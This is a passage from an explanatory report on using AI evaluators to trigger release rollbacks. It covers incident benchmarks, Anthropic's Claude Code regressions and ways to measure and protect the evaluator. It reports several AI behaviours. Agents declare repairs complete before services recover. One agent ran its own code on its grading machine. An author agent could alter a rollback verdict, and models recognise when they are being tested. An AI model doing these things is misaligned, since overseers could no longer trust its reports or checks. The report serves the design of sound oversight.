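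Customers, however, experienced 11% more disruption in the fixed table's runs than in runs where nobody intervened. Six of the 18 AI configurations also did worse than no action, the worst by about 50%. These comparisons are noisy. One agent that never changed anything still appeared to reduce disruption by 7%, and another scored 24% worse than no action after making only five changes across three runs.

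Stronger models do better on single incidents. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,000 trials of ten combinations of models and tools, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The best combination passed 64.3% of its trials. To pass, a repair had to hold under continuing traffic and survive a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger.

The agents usually found the right repair quickly but judged the outcome badly. In 1,638 trials they carried out every step of the reference repair, yet 672 of those trials failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a queue was still draining. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, often because it kept changing settings that were already right. Of 595 partial repairs, the agents declared 549 complete, and only 15 passed.

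Raising the models' reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting improved the pass rate by less than five percentage points and more than doubled the cost. Waiting didn't help either, because agents that waited tended to keep making adjustments. This suggests giving the verdict on recovery to an evaluator that can observe the service but can't change it, and fixing the observation period in advance. The benchmarks by Fu and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and Clark and colleagues take a similar approach, using a program rather than a language model to decide whether the service has recovered.

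The benchmarks provide much less evidence about false alarms. Fu and colleagues compared 13 benchmarks, including their own, and found that only one fully included cases where the right response is to change nothing, while AIOpsLab did so in part. Most real releases are good, so an agent could score well on the other benchmarks and still roll back far too many good releases.

### Regressions that the tests did not show

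The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 show how an evaluator can fail even when a company tests carefully. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the three changes behind them:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April |
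| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April |

The changes failed for different reasons. Before Anthropic cut the reasoning effort, it measured a slight loss of intelligence and decided the faster responses were worth it, but users disagreed. An evaluator set to allow a slight loss would have let the release continue, so the fault was in how much loss the company had decided to tolerate.

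The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company.

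Anthropic spent several weeks testing the instruction to write less and saw no regression in the evaluations it ran. After the complaints, it ran a broader set, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is hard to detect reliably. If it meant three percentage points on a pass rate of about 70%, a simple comparison would need roughly 3,800 tasks per version.

An AI evaluator that read only the original results would have had no reason to trigger a rollback. One that also read user reports might have detected the problem sooner, although Anthropic says the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

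paddo compares this with an earlier episode at OpenAI, in which an update made its model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The tests passed, some people who tried the update said it felt wrong, and the company released it anyway. Those people had useful evidence but no power to act on it. Testers should probably have a trigger as well, even if they can't point to a number.

A rollback trigger does not have to be automatic. According to @IT, Claude instances at Anthropic nicknamed "superfans" watch individual components and post in Slack, catching subtle problems that people used to overlook. This is slower than an automatic trigger, but a false alarm takes only as long to deal with as reading a message.

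### Updating the evaluator

After the complaints, Anthropic asked two of its models to review the change that contained the session bug. Given the other repositories needed for context, the newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. The same evaluator settings can therefore produce a different verdict after a model update, and an update could make the evaluator worse as well as better.

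A team can keep the same evaluator model throughout a release, record its version with each verdict, and test a new model on old cases before switching, as the Claude Code team does with its AI reviewer. Lonkar also warns that a change can affect how reliable the evaluator is. For example, it can make an agent's answers longer and more confident, which leads the evaluator to rate them too highly.

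Lonkar's remedy is to score a sample of cases twice, once with the everyday evaluator and once with a trusted reference such as a panel of people. If D_E is the improvement that the everyday evaluator reports and D_R is the improvement under the reference, the evaluator's bias toward the new version is

b = E[D_E − D_R]

where E means the average over cases. If the evaluator reports a gain of three points but favours the new version by five, the change has actually made things worse by two.

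With the cautious statistical bound that Lonkar uses, the method needs about 9,600 cases for each new version to measure the bias to within five points at 95% confidence. Real scores usually vary less than the bound assumes, so fewer cases would often be enough, but a company still couldn't repeat the measurement for hundreds of releases a day. Measuring the bias when the evaluator's model changes, and occasionally in between, seems more realistic. Lonkar has tested the framework only in simulation.

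### Keeping the evaluator in check

A hard limit that no AI can veto seems the best protection against shared blind spots, but it should be narrow. Tian and colleagues' table triggered rollbacks for many kinds of error or delay, whether or not a release had caused them. A rule that rolls back only the version under test, after comparing it directly with the old one, should cause fewer pointless rollbacks.

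The team should store the limits, the metrics and the reference version where neither the author agent nor the evaluator can change them. The evaluator's account needs little more than read access and one command that reverses the current release. That command needs to be exempt from the deployment gate. The playbook's sample gate requires authorisation for any command containing the words "deploy" and "production", so it would also delay a rollback command containing both words.

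Separate credentials also protect the evaluator from tampering. In an early version of Fu and colleagues' benchmark, an agent ran its own code on the machine that graded it. An agent that wrote a release and had similar access to the rollback evaluator could change the verdict without touching the release.

A team can estimate how often an evaluator misses faults by giving it releases with known faults. Tian and colleagues' catalogue includes a useful kind, plausible code changes that pass their ordinary tests but contain a defect. If the evaluator catches all of 150 such faults, its true miss rate on faults of that kind is probably below 2%. The set also needs harmless releases, and the faulty ones should look ordinary, because an evaluator that recognises a test may check more carefully than usual. Fu and colleagues cite research in which a model often recognised that it was being tested.

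Uncertain cases can go to a person. Three similar designs sort releases into three groups. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) releases a build if every measure meets its target, rejects it if any falls far short, and sends near misses to engineers. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) runs three sets of tests and lets any one of them block the release, even if the other two pass. *AgentAssay* (2026) sends inconclusive results to manual review.

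These designs work before deployment, when holding a release harms nobody. After deployment, customers keep using the new version while the evaluator waits for a person to respond. Suppose a service handles 100 requests a second and the new version makes an extra 0.5% of them fail. If a canary with 1% of traffic keeps running for eight hours until an engineer wakes up, about 144 more requests fail. With 20% of traffic, the figure is 2,880. An evaluator that asks for help therefore needs a deadline. If nobody responds by then, the system should restore the old version unless the security team has said in advance that the old version is more dangerous.
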